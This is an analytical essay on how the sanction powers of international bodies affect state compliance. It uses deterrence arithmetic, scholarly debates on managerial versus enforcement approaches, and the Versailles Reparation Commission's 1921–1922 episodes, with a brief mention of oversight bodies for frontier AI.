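# How the sanction powers of international bodies affect compliance

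## What an enforcement mandate contains

States set up international bodies by treaty to manage matters that no state can manage alone, such as trade rules, epidemics, arms limits and war debts. Most of these bodies collect information, host negotiations and give advice. Some can also declare that a state has broken its obligations and penalize it, with measures ranging from published criticism to armed force. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about how much these powers change what states do. The question matters to anyone who drafts or judges a treaty, including those who now propose an international body to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

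The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement with Germany, contains an unusually bare enforcement mandate. The US State Department's annotated *Annex II (1 to 23)* sets out a Reparation Commission whose decisions bound Germany at once. Germany had a right to a hearing but no part in the decisions. In case of "voluntary default", the Allied governments could respond with economic and financial reprisals, which Germany agreed in advance not to regard as acts of war. The question for compliance is whether a state declared in default by a body with such powers pays or resists.

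Whether a state complies depends partly on its own interests and partly on the enforcement mandate, the legal text that says who may find a breach, who decides the response, what responses are allowed, who carries them out and how they end. A breach finding is the formal decision that a party has failed to meet an obligation. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a party because of a breach finding. This definition excludes much of what newspapers call sanctions. For example, a tariff that a government raises to win a concession in an unrelated negotiation is not a sanction in this sense, because nobody has found a breach.

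### Compliance, defection and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches the obligation, whether or not the obligation caused it. Beth Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998) starts from a similar definition by Oran Young, under which a violation occurs when behaviour departs "significantly" from what the rule prescribes. People can easily disagree about what counts as significant, and Simmons warns that governments often keep their conduct ambiguous on purpose.

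She also separates obeying a standing rule from obeying a ruling, a distinction she credits to the lawyer Roger Fisher. When a body has the power to punish, a state can obey its ruling while still breaking the rule, for example by paying a fine and carrying on as before. She does not count it as compliance when a state merely gives in to an adversary's demand. But she concedes that agreements between unequal parties are rarely quite voluntary, and that a government may obey partly out of obligation and partly because it feels coerced. Germany in 1919 is a clear example.

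Non-compliance can be innocent. A ministry may have no inspectors, or two competent lawyers may read one clause in two ways. (How many breaches are of this innocent kind is the main point at issue between the managerial approach, which favours help and dialogue, and the enforcement approach, which holds that states keep demanding agreements only if someone punishes breaches.) Defection is deliberate non-compliance, and it takes four forms:

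- Open refusal: the state remains a party and does not perform.
- Concealment: the state pretends to perform. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale-catch data so as to appear to be within its quota.
- Withdrawal: the state leaves the treaty or the body. This may be perfectly lawful, but the obligation stops governing the state's behaviour all the same.
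- Retaliation: the state strikes back at the body or at the members that punished it.

A sanction that deters open refusal can lead a state to conceal its noncompliance instead. A body that counted only open refusals would record that shift as an improvement.

Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which Raustiala defines as how far a rule induces desired changes in behaviour. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, apart from the Soviet figures, but the quotas changed almost nothing. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* describes a similar pattern in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The protocol measured emission cuts against 1990, before the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time its commitment applied and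 could comply without doing anything further.

A law can also have an effect when compliance is poor. Los Angeles tried for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act and failed. In the late 1980s it could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year; by 1999 the official estimate was under sixty. Raustiala allows that other causes may have contributed, but finds it hard to argue that the law had no positive effect. He attributes the pattern among treaties to the fact that governments write the rules that will bind them and can set standards they are sure to meet. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence until one knows what the rule required and what the state would have done anyway.

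Some scholars have concluded from this that researchers should drop compliance altogether and study behaviour directly. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. For enforcement mandates she is surely right, since a breach finding concerns only compliance, and no tribunal can punish a state because a rule turned out to be useless. But anyone judging whether a power to punish is worth having needs to look at effectiveness too, because states will comply with an undemanding rule whether or not the sanction has any effect.

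### Two meanings of "unilateral"

Writers on enforcement use the word "unilateral" for two different things. One is imposed power, which a body may use against a party without that party's consent at the time. The other is single-member action, in which one member invokes the body's mandate to apply a sanction on its own judgement rather than that of the members together.

Imposed power is fairly common, and it often rests on consent the target gave earlier. A state that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts compulsory dispute settlement, so a later ruling against it does not need its agreement. If the state loses and will not change its conduct, the member that complained may withdraw trade concessions from it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011), a study of how international law is enforced, explains that the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body has by then found the breach and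 capped the amount. The withdrawal is therefore not single-member action, even though one government carries it out.

In a countermeasure, by contrast, an injured state stops performing some of its own duties towards the state that wronged it, without involving an international body. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a 1978 air-traffic dispute. France had turned back an American airline's flight because of a change of planes in London, and the United States responded by making French airlines file their flight schedules before any tribunal had ruled on which side was right.

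The Versailles mandate is easy to misread because it was "unilateral" in both senses. The Commission could impose binding decisions, and the treaty also allowed "such other measures as the respective Governments may determine to be necessary", which left room for members to act on their own judgement. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923, after the Commission found Germany in breach despite the British delegate's vote against. Reparation payments then practically ceased, according to the State Department's notes.

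The Ruhr occupation is evidence that a state may resist when some members of a divided body carry out enforcement on their own. It is much weaker evidence that states resist any power used without their consent, though the label "unilateral enforcement" may suggest that conclusion. We can infer less from it about how Germany would have responded to a penalty that all the creditors had chosen and applied together.

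The confusion also affects drafting, because the two problems need different clauses. A fair hearing, an appeal and clear terms of exit address the worry about imposed power, but they would not stop one member from acting before the others agree. To prevent that, the mandate has to require a joint decision before anyone acts.

### The five choices

Every enforcement mandate settles five matters, and where the text is silent, practice will settle them.

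An enforcement mandate determines who decides whether a member has committed a breach. It can give this task to a court, expert staff or a political council, or leave each member to judge for itself. Hathaway and Shapiro call a system "adjudicated" if nobody may punish until some body has made a determination that is authoritative for the parties. That body need not be a court, but the member who wants to punish cannot be the only judge of whether a breach occurred.

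Someone must then decide how to respond to a breach, and it need not be the organ that found it. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the Reparation Commission gave notice of a default and could recommend action, but the governments chose what action to take. In principle, splitting the two roles keeps the politics of the penalty from influencing the finding. It also means that a finding can lead to no action, or to stronger action than those who made it expected.

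Mandates differ in how wide a range of responses they allow. The Dispute Settlement Body sets a ceiling on WTO retaliation case by case, while the Versailles phrase about necessary measures set none. Hathaway and Shapiro add another variable, whether the response must be in kind. An in-kind response denies the offender the same sort of benefit it denied others, such as landing rights. This is easy to justify between two airlines' home countries, but it makes little sense when the breach harms everyone, as atmospheric pollution does, because polluting in response would hurt the states that kept the rule.

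A mandate also sets who applies the penalty and whether they are allowed or required to do so. The WTO permits the complaining state to retaliate but does not require it to. The United Nations Security Council can order all UN members to cut economic relations with a target. Members have fewer obligations under a permissive mandate, but the penalty then depends on whether the states allowed to apply it have the means and the motive. A small state that wins its case against a large one may have neither.

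Finally, a mandate needs a way to end the penalty. Under the international rules on countermeasures, an injured state must stop as soon as the offender complies. The Security Council's 1992 measures against Libya instead ran until the Council decided that Libya had complied. Under the Libyan formula, a government that has complied still depends on the votes of those who punished it, and any permanent member of the Council can veto its relief. A government that foresees this has less reason to comply.

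### A ladder of powers

The responses available to international bodies range from publicity to force. The table gives one example of a body for each type of response. Hathaway and Shapiro discuss all of these powers except fines, for which the example comes from the European Union's treaties.

| Power | Body | What the target loses | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a critical report | UN Human Rights Committee | Standing with other governments and its own public | The committee |
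| Suspending votes or benefits | World Health Organization | Voting rights and services | The organisation's assembly of members |
| Fining | Court of Justice of the European Union | Money | The target, by paying |
| Restricting or banning trade | World Trade Organization | Access to a market | The member that complained |
| Using force | UN Security Council | Military control, possibly territory | The armed forces of willing members |

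The powers are ordered by type, and only roughly by how much they hurt a state. A rich government may care little about a fine but a great deal about losing its vote. The World Health Organization may suspend the voting rights and services of a member that fails to meet its financial obligations, but the state remains a member. The European court normally fines a state only for ignoring an earlier judgment.

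The force of a sanction also depends on what happens if the offender ignores it. Hathaway and Shapiro illustrate this with medieval Iceland, which had a legislature and an elaborate system of courts but no police. A petty offender owed a fine of three marks. If he did not pay, he became a lesser outlaw, lost his property and had to leave the country for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw, whom anyone could kill with impunity and nobody could lawfully shelter. Hathaway and Shapiro call such a sequence an enforcement chain. Offenders paid partly because they thought the law legitimate and partly because they could foresee the penalties for not paying. A mandate that provides for a fine but no penalty for non-payment has only the first step of such a chain.

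### Why the members do the enforcing

As the table shows, a body can act alone on the lower rungs because it controls its own reports, votes and services, but it has no markets to close or troops to send. The founders of the United Nations meant to give the Security Council troops. Article 43 of the UN Charter calls on members to sign agreements placing armed forces at the Council's disposal, but no member had signed one when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in 2011. The Council has instead relied on members to fight with its approval, as in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991.

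This reluctance is understandable. Raustiala points out that a majority within a state can legitimately impose rules on a minority, whereas treaties are bargains between sovereign equals and draw their authority from consent. A government that helps to equip an international police force also risks that the force may one day be used against it.

As Simmons (2010) observes in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, most treaties have no strong outside enforcer. An agreement without one has to be "self-enforcing", which means that each party keeps to it for as long as it gains more from continuing than from breaking it off. If one party breaches the agreement, the others punish it by reducing or ending the benefits they were providing and by trusting it less next time.

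Hathaway and Shapiro call denying the benefits of cooperation and membership "outcasting". They object to the common view that international law is not real law because it lacks police. Medieval Icelanders did not regard the absence of a king's officers as a defect, and some legal systems have left the use of force to others on principle. The argument persuasively answers the claim that international law has no enforcement at all, but it is less useful to a drafter, who needs to know whether the members will do their part.

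Member states might not apply a sanction, because doing so has a cost. An embargo reduces sales for exporters in the states that join it, while every member benefits if the target gives way, including those that kept trading. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* applies the idea to the penalties in environmental treaties. Simmons notes that even the damage to a state's reputation can be too small for this reason, if each government leaves it to the others to treat the offender as untrustworthy.

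Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting is also limited because it relies on the benefits of cooperation. Excluding a state harms it only if it benefited from taking part, so a government that gains little from the body can ignore the threat, however carefully the mandate is worded.

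## Working out whether a penalty can deter

A penalty can improve compliance only if states breach their obligations on purpose and would stop if the consequences were worse. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), one of the main statements of the managerial approach, argues that deliberate breach is rare. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replies that states comply so well largely because they sign treaties that require little of them. If Chayes and Chayes are right, drafters should put most of their effort into reporting and assistance. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, a demanding treaty with a weak penalty clause will probably fail.

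### The managerial argument

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. As far as they know, no data support the lawyer Louis Henkin's often-repeated remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record. Chayes and Chayes consider the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, just as untestable. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, because they find it more useful for people who draft and run treaties.

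They then explain why the assumption is plausible. Officials have little time, so once a government has accepted a rule, its ministries usually follow it without weighing the pros and cons again, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Governments also negotiate treaties for years and revise their ideas of their own interests as they go, so the result should suit most of the states that join. Finally, governments believe that treaties are binding. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with some military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have put every kind of cooperation at risk.

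Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. One example of lack of capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so a fine would not have led them to report.

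A treaty can also survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go a little over the speed limit. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was widely regarded as a deliberate breach of the missile treaty, which required such radars to be at the edge of the national territory. The United States protested for years and tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, but it never seriously pursued withdrawal. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

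Chayes and Chayes conclude that formal sanctions deserve little emphasis, because they are costly, hard to organise and may not work. A body does better to settle disputes about what a rule means, help states that lack the capacity to comply, and make every state's conduct visible. A government that has to keep justifying its conduct gradually runs out of excuses. It must then either obey the rule or openly defy it, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

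This argument is persuasive about innocent breaches but much less so about deliberate ones. Chayes and Chayes base their claim that wilful violation is infrequent on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs", which is weak evidence, especially since they have just denied that anyone can measure compliance. Some of their own examples of success also involved threats. Japan joined a temporary moratorium on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after long exhortation had failed. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after American hints about trade and a threat that the treaty's members would not hold their next conference in Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes report these cases openly and exempt "egregious" breaches from their advice, but those are the breaches that penalty clauses are meant to address.

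### Shallow treaties and deep ones

*On Compliance* cites a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, which is the closest it comes to a count. In two hundred years of American foreign relations, Keohane found only forty interesting cases in which the government had to seriously consider whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. Such cases may be few because governments avoid making inconvenient commitments.

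Downs and colleagues base their reply on that possibility. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut by 75 percent play as accurately as the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties in a similar way, as with the whaling quotas, so to interpret compliance we need to know the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

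To show why depth matters, they model a trade agreement as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating while the other cooperates, but both lose if both cheat. Two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. That exact limit depends on assumptions about what tariffs are worth to each side, so it should not be applied to a real treaty. The more useful general result is that, beyond some depth, no punishment available to the two sides is large enough to deter cheating.

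Downs and colleagues also use the model to separate deterrence from fairness. For a punishment to deter, the offender must lose at least as much as it gained. The harm to the victim may be larger or smaller than that gain, and the punishment does not have to match it.

The historical evidence is uneven. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under way. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Because these agreements were shallow, good compliance with them proves little. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and states broke it repeatedly. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each a fifth larger than announced, which unclear treaty terms cannot explain.

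The trade system gives better evidence that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement, because its rules and enforcement tightened together over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, a losing party could veto the ruling against it. Under the WTO, rulings and requests to retaliate are approved unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

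Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examines fifty environmental agreements signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for strength of enforcement and for depth, which they measured by how much behaviour had changed since signature, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two. This high correlation does not show that penalties caused the change, because governments that are keen to change may both change their behaviour more and accept penalties more readily. Downs calls the measure crude. He would prefer to compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but states seldom make deep agreements without it.

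Downs is more convincing about the rarity of punishment. Managerial writers often point out that international bodies hardly ever punish anyone. He replies that nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so rare punishment is consistent with either a useless penalty or a very effective one.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited the oil that ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the members changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep the oil out of the discharged water. Compliance became almost complete. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that states could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine.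 The new rule made breaches both easier to find and more expensive, so the case cannot show which change improved compliance.

The enforcement argument has weaknesses too. The treaties that cut American and Soviet arsenals deeply at the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions, although Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they looked, given the Soviet political collapse. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement together. I don't think the record shows that penalties are the main cause of compliance, but it does suggest that a treaty that asks states to give up something valuable needs more than reporting and assistance.

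### A model of deterrence

A calculation with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, illustrates how detection, political will and severity combine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | What a state gains by breaching | 30 |
| p | Chance that the body finds a breach that has occurred | 0.6 |
| q | Chance that members apply the sanction after a breach finding | 0.5 |
| S | What the sanction costs the target | to be worked out |
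| E | What it costs the target to leave | 60 |
| f | Chance that the body wrongly finds an innocent member in breach | 0.05 or 0.3 |

A state that breaches collects g for certain. It suffers the sanction only if the body finds the breach and the members then act, so its expected penalty is p × q × S. If the state cares only about expected gains and losses, deterrence requires

pqS ≥ g.

With these numbers, p × q is 0.3, so S must be at least 100, more than three times the gain from breaching. A penalty equal to the gain of 30 would carry an expected loss of only 9, so the state would breach. If the members became more dependable and q rose to 0.9, a sanction of about 56 would be enough.

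Detection may also deter violations in a way the formula does not show. Downs and colleagues quote an argument by Chayes and Chayes that likely discovery reduces the expected benefit of a violation, whether or not sanctions follow. This is plausible when a breach benefits the offender only while it stays secret, but less so when the offender still benefits from an open breach, such as a tariff.

### The option to leave

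Suppose that a state would lose 100 by accepting a sanction (S) but only 60 by leaving the body (E). It will leave, so the effective penalty is the smaller of S and E. The expected penalty falls to 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is less than the gain of 30, so it does not deter the state. Raising S to 200 or 1,000 would not help, because the state could still leave and lose only 60.

The drafter then has to change the other quantities. With an effective penalty of 60, deterrence requires p × q to be at least 0.5, so if detection stays at 0.6, the members must apply the sanction in at least five out of six detected cases. If a member lost less than 50 by leaving, even punishing every detected violation would not deter it at that rate of detection.

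The other solution is to discourage members from leaving, either by making membership more valuable or by penalizing non-members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models the second approach for climate policy. Without sanctions on non-members, the only stable coalitions in the model cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on non-members can hold a large coalition together. Barrett and Kaufman (2024) make a related proposal for single-industry climate agreements that link obligations to trade access.

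### Innocent members and broad discretion

Penalties also affect whether states that never intend to breach will join. Such a state faces a participation constraint, meaning that it joins and stays only if membership is worth more to it than staying out. Suppose that membership is worth 10 more than staying out, before counting any risk of wrongful punishment, and that leaving is difficult. An innocent member's expected loss is f × q × S, where f is the chance of a wrong finding. With q at 0.5 and S at 100, a 5 percent chance of a wrong finding gives an expected loss of 2.5, so the state still wants to join. A 30 percent chance gives an expected loss of 15, so it refuses. The break-even point is 20 percent.

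Wrong findings also weaken deterrence, which the simple condition leaves out. A state that expects to be punished even when it complies has less to lose by breaking the rules. It is deterred only by the extra risk of punishment that a violation brings, so the condition becomes (p − f)qS ≥ g, where f is the chance of a wrong finding against a compliant state. If f is 0.3, the sanction would have to rise from 100 to 200, and a compliant member's expected loss would then be 30.

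If innocent members can leave at a loss of 60, their expected loss at f = 0.3 is 9, and they join after all. But guilty members can use the same exit to escape a larger penalty, as the previous calculation showed. Easing withdrawal to reassure cautious governments therefore also lowers the maximum penalty.

These results count against broad discretion, at least where the sanction is heavy. If a body can decide after the event what counts as a breach, careful governments cannot know whether they are safe, and they will assume a high f. If it can also choose any penalty, they cannot put an upper limit on S. The Versailles clause set no such limit, because it allowed whatever measures the governments thought necessary. Discretion over whether to punish affects some states differently from others. A government with powerful friends can expect a low q and may breach with some confidence, while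 an unpopular one may fear punishment even if it complies. The body could then lose members that comply while failing to deter well-connected ones.

Discretion is useful because rigid rules also punish trivial and accidental breaches. To keep heavy penalties tolerable when the evidence is uncertain, Downs suggests requiring more proof before punishing, and punishing more severely when the proof is there. Suppose a stricter standard of proof cuts f from 0.3 to 0.05 but also lets some guilty states escape, so that p falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The sanction then has to be about 133 instead of 200, and an innocent member's expected loss is a little over 3. Downs warns that politicians find such a rule hard to defend because opponents will accuse them of ignoring violations.

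Downs tested whether strong enforcement keeps states from joining at all, as some scholars argue, by looking at seven environmental agreements that began with few members and strict enforcement. Their membership grew by an average of 308 percent. The sample is small, and large percentage increases are easy to reach from a small start, but the result suggests that governments will join a strict body if they want what it offers.

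### The members' reasons to punish

A treaty can set S but not q. As Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, no state has to join a treaty, and no higher authority can reliably force a member to keep its word. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, in Simmons's sense, for the punishers as well as the target. The punishers will carry out a threat only if doing so is in their interest when the time comes.

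In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. One model allows only "renegotiation-proof" agreements, under which the members would not all prefer to forgive an offender and start again after a breach. In both models, a treaty among many countries achieves little more than no treaty.

WTO members can pass the test, as a dispute over steel shows. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the WTO found unlawful. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes the success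 to a threat that Europe had reason to carry out, and to benefits of membership so large that neither side thought of leaving. In the model, q and E were both high. He also notes the flaw that Europe could threaten retaliation only long after the tariffs began, which probably helps to explain why the breach was attractive.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to cut its emissions, but in 2005 they were about 30 percent above its target, and a later government gave up on meeting it. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. After the United States stayed out of Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan obtained more generous accounting rules in return for ratifying. When 195 states agreed on the Paris climate accord,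 Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether they had managed it because the agreement required so little.

In *The rational enforcement of international law*, Thompson (2009) describes a sanctioners' dilemma, in which states are tempted to leave punishment to others. Punishing harms a state materially, such as through lost trade, and politically, since other governments may see the punishment as bullying and respond in kind. In his model, a state punishes if the breach harms it more than punishing would, counting both kinds of harm.

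Suppose the strongest member would lose 10 if a breach went unpunished and 8 if it imposed trade sanctions. It will impose them if the other members approve, but not if their disapproval would add 5 to its loss from sanctions, bringing it to 13. A finding of breach that other governments trust can reduce that disapproval, so a fair procedure may raise q as well as lower f. Thompson adds that a large state may punish alone if it gains enough from the rule, or if it fears that tolerating one violation will encourage others.

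Harsher sanctions can also hurt the members that impose them, because a wider embargo usually costs them more. If doubling the sanction from 100 to 200 makes the members half as likely to apply it, the expected penalty stays at 30 and the target has no more reason to comply.

In a theoretical analysis, McEvoy finds that when enforcement is costly, fewer environmental agreements are worth making, but those that do form attract more members. This may be because enforcement is only worthwhile when more states share the cost.

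### Domestic politics, resentment and incapacity

The model treats a state as one actor that adds up gains and losses, and this is often wrong. The politician who decides on a breach may collect the gain while the public bears the penalty. Downs and colleagues think this explains why governments kept the penalties under GATT low. Leaders knew that in a recession an industry might offer them more political support for protection than any credible penalty would take away, and they wanted to be free to accept that support. The European threat against Florida's citrus growers partly avoided this problem, because it targeted voters whom the president needed.

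The formula also omits resentment. German payments practically ceased after French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr. The model cannot account for this reaction, because in it a larger penalty always makes breach less attractive. Punishment can make defiance popular and so raise g. It may also damage the habits that had kept a state compliant. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions crowd out voluntary performance, and explore whether the same happens between states.

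The gain from breach also changes over time. American chemical firms developed substitutes for CFCs, which Downs says gave them a reason to lobby for the Montreal Protocol instead of against it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models climate agreements as a game in which countries both emit and invest in green technology, so their choices now affect what compliance costs them later.

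The model does not apply to a state that cannot comply, because the state has no choice for the penalty to influence. A sanction on a ministry without inspectors takes away money it might have used to hire some. Downs accepts this but points out that incapacity is partly a choice, since governments decide how much staff and attention to give a treaty. He also warns that if a body responds to every failure by providing funds, other states may conclude that compliance is not urgent.

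## Deciding who finds a breach and who answers it

The creditors rewrote the Reparation Commission's rules twice between 1920 and 1930, and Germany was the debtor throughout, so we can compare several ways of deciding who finds a breach and who responds to it. The comparison is imperfect because the size of the payments, the German currency and the supply of foreign loans also changed.

### Seats, votes and the American absence

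Annex II to Part VIII of the Treaty of Versailles let seven governments appoint delegates to the Reparation Commission, but no more than five could vote on any question. The United States, Britain, France and Italy always had a vote. Belgium usually had the fifth, but Japan replaced it on questions of damage at sea, and the future Yugoslavia replaced it on matters concerning Austria, Hungary or Bulgaria. The Commission met in private. It had to follow "justice, equity and good faith", but was not bound by any particular code of law or rules of evidence.

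Most decisions, including a finding of default, needed only a majority, with an abstention counting as a vote against. Three delegates could therefore declare Germany in default. But paragraph 13 required unanimity to cancel any part of the debt, grant long postponements, settle the terms of German bonds or interpret the reparation part of the treaty, so a single delegate could block any of these decisions.

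Under paragraph 17 the Commission notified the "interested Powers" of a default, and under paragraph 18 "the respective Governments" determined the necessary measures. But paragraph 17 said "default" and paragraph 18 said "voluntary default", which left room for a separate decision on whether Germany had defaulted deliberately. On 26 December 1922 the Commission ruled unanimously that the two terms had the same meaning. From then on, a single majority vote finding a default was enough to permit sanctions.

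The United States never took its seat, because the Senate did not ratify the treaty. An unofficial observer attended most meetings without a vote. In October 1919 the American Secretary of State wrote that the prospect of American membership had done much to make the other signatories accept a commission with such broad powers (quoted in the notes in the US State Department's *Annex II*). Without the American vote, the four remaining delegates often split evenly. The French delegate held the chair as a courtesy to the host country, and the treaty gave the chairman a second vote in a tie. France, which was due 52 percent of Germany's payments, could therefore settle any tie in its own favour.

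France did not need this casting vote in the decision that preceded the Ruhr occupation, because the French, Italian and Belgian delegates outvoted the British one by three to one. If an American delegate had sided with Britain, the majority would still have won by three to two. An American could have changed the outcome only by persuading one of those three delegates to switch, or by giving the French government a reason to hold back after the vote.

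### Party and judge

Germany objected to this arrangement before signing. The US State Department's *Annex I* records that the German delegation argued in 1919 that the Commission would be both party and judge. The delegation proposed a German commission to work alongside the Allied one, and a mixed court of arbitration with a neutral chairman to settle disagreements between them. The Allies welcomed the German commission but refused to give up the final say. They replied that the Reparation Commission would only set what Germany owed, satisfy itself that Germany could pay, and report any default to the governments.

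Germany's objection soon had practical consequences. The treaty required Germany to deliver the equivalent of 20 billion gold marks by 1 May 1921. In January 1921 Germany claimed it had already delivered more than 21 billion. The Commission rejected items worth over 15 billion and replied that Germany would be at least 12 billion short. According to the notes in the US State Department's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, much of the gap arose because the two sides valued a few large items differently. Germany valued the merchant ships it had surrendered at 7.3 billion and some abandoned property at 2.5 billion. The Commission thought the two together would raise no more than 1 billion, though it doubled that figure when calculating the shortfall.

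The Commission may well have been right, since few buyers would have paid 7.3 billion marks for a fleet in 1921. But its members represented the governments that would have to give credit for the ships, and the treaty provided no neutral valuer. In March Germany asked for a mixed valuation commission, in effect repeating its 1919 proposal. In the deterrence model, a debtor in this position will expect a high rate of wrong findings even if most findings are correct, so it has less reason to pay.

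### The threats of 1921

The creditors could not agree on a total debt at Versailles, so the treaty left the figure open. In January 1921 they agreed in Paris to demand 42 annual payments, rising from 2 to 6 billion gold marks. On 3 March, at a conference in London, they gave Germany four days to accept or offer something equivalent. Germany did neither, and on 8 March about 10,000 French and 5,000 Belgian infantry, with two squadrons of British cavalry, moved into Duisburg, Ruhrort and Düsseldorf, east of the Rhine. The creditors also set up a customs regime in the occupied territory.

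In this episode the creditor governments both found the breach and answered it. The president of the conference announced on 3 March that Germany was "deliberately in default", three weeks before the Commission made its own finding. The creditors were united and imposed a real sanction, but Germany still failed to pay a billion marks due on 23 March.

The next attempt went better. On 27 April the Commission unanimously set the damage at 132 billion gold marks, about half of what the creditors had claimed. On 5 May the Allied governments gave Germany six days to accept the Commission's payment schedule, and added demands about disarmament and the trial of accused war criminals. They threatened to occupy the Ruhr if Germany did not comply by 12 May. The German government accepted without conditions on 11 May. By 31 August, according to a chronology in *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*, it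 had paid the first billion in full.

The May ultimatum is the best evidence in this case that a threat of sanctions could change Germany's conduct. All the main creditors supported it, a body had set the amount unanimously, and Germany could avoid the penalty by taking a specific action. The threat to the industrial heartland was also much more serious than the occupation of three towns.

But the demand had become lighter too. The schedule divided the debt into A and B bonds, which came to 50 billion marks, and C bonds, which made up the other 82 billion but would bear no interest until the Commission was satisfied that Germany could pay it. In April Germany had offered, through the American government, to accept a capital debt of 50 billion if it could raise an international loan. So the debt Germany had to start servicing in 1921 was the same size as its own offer. A threat may have been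 necessary to get Germany to sign, but it did not have to get Germany to start servicing all 132 billion.

Germany's acceptance also did not lead to lasting compliance. When the Commission's Committee of Guarantees visited Berlin in June 1921, one gold mark cost 14 paper marks. By its second visit that autumn, after Germany had bought foreign currency for the first billion, a gold mark cost 30. In December the Chancellor told the Commission that he did not know how Germany could make the payments due in January and February. In March 1922 the Commission cut the cash due that year from 2 billion gold marks to 720 million, with another 1,450 million due in goods. Judging the threat by the government's acceptance alone would therefore overstate its effect.

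### From a timber shortfall to the Ruhr

The dispute that led to the occupation of the Ruhr was about wood. France had ordered 55,000 cubic metres of sawn timber and 200,000 telegraph poles for delivery in 1922. By 15 December it had received 35,000 cubic metres and 65,000 poles. The Commission heard German officials explain the delays, and on 26 December it voted first on the facts and then on their legal classification. All four delegates agreed that Germany had not completed the orders. Three of them, with Sir John Bradbury of Britain dissenting, then agreed that this amounted to a default under paragraph 17, a finding that opened the way to sanctions.

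The Commission had a milder option. In its March 1922 letter fixing the year's payments, it had said that if German obstruction held up deliveries, it would require extra cash of equal value at the end of the year. Britain wanted to apply that clause, but France, backed by Belgium and Italy, insisted on paragraphs 17 and 18.

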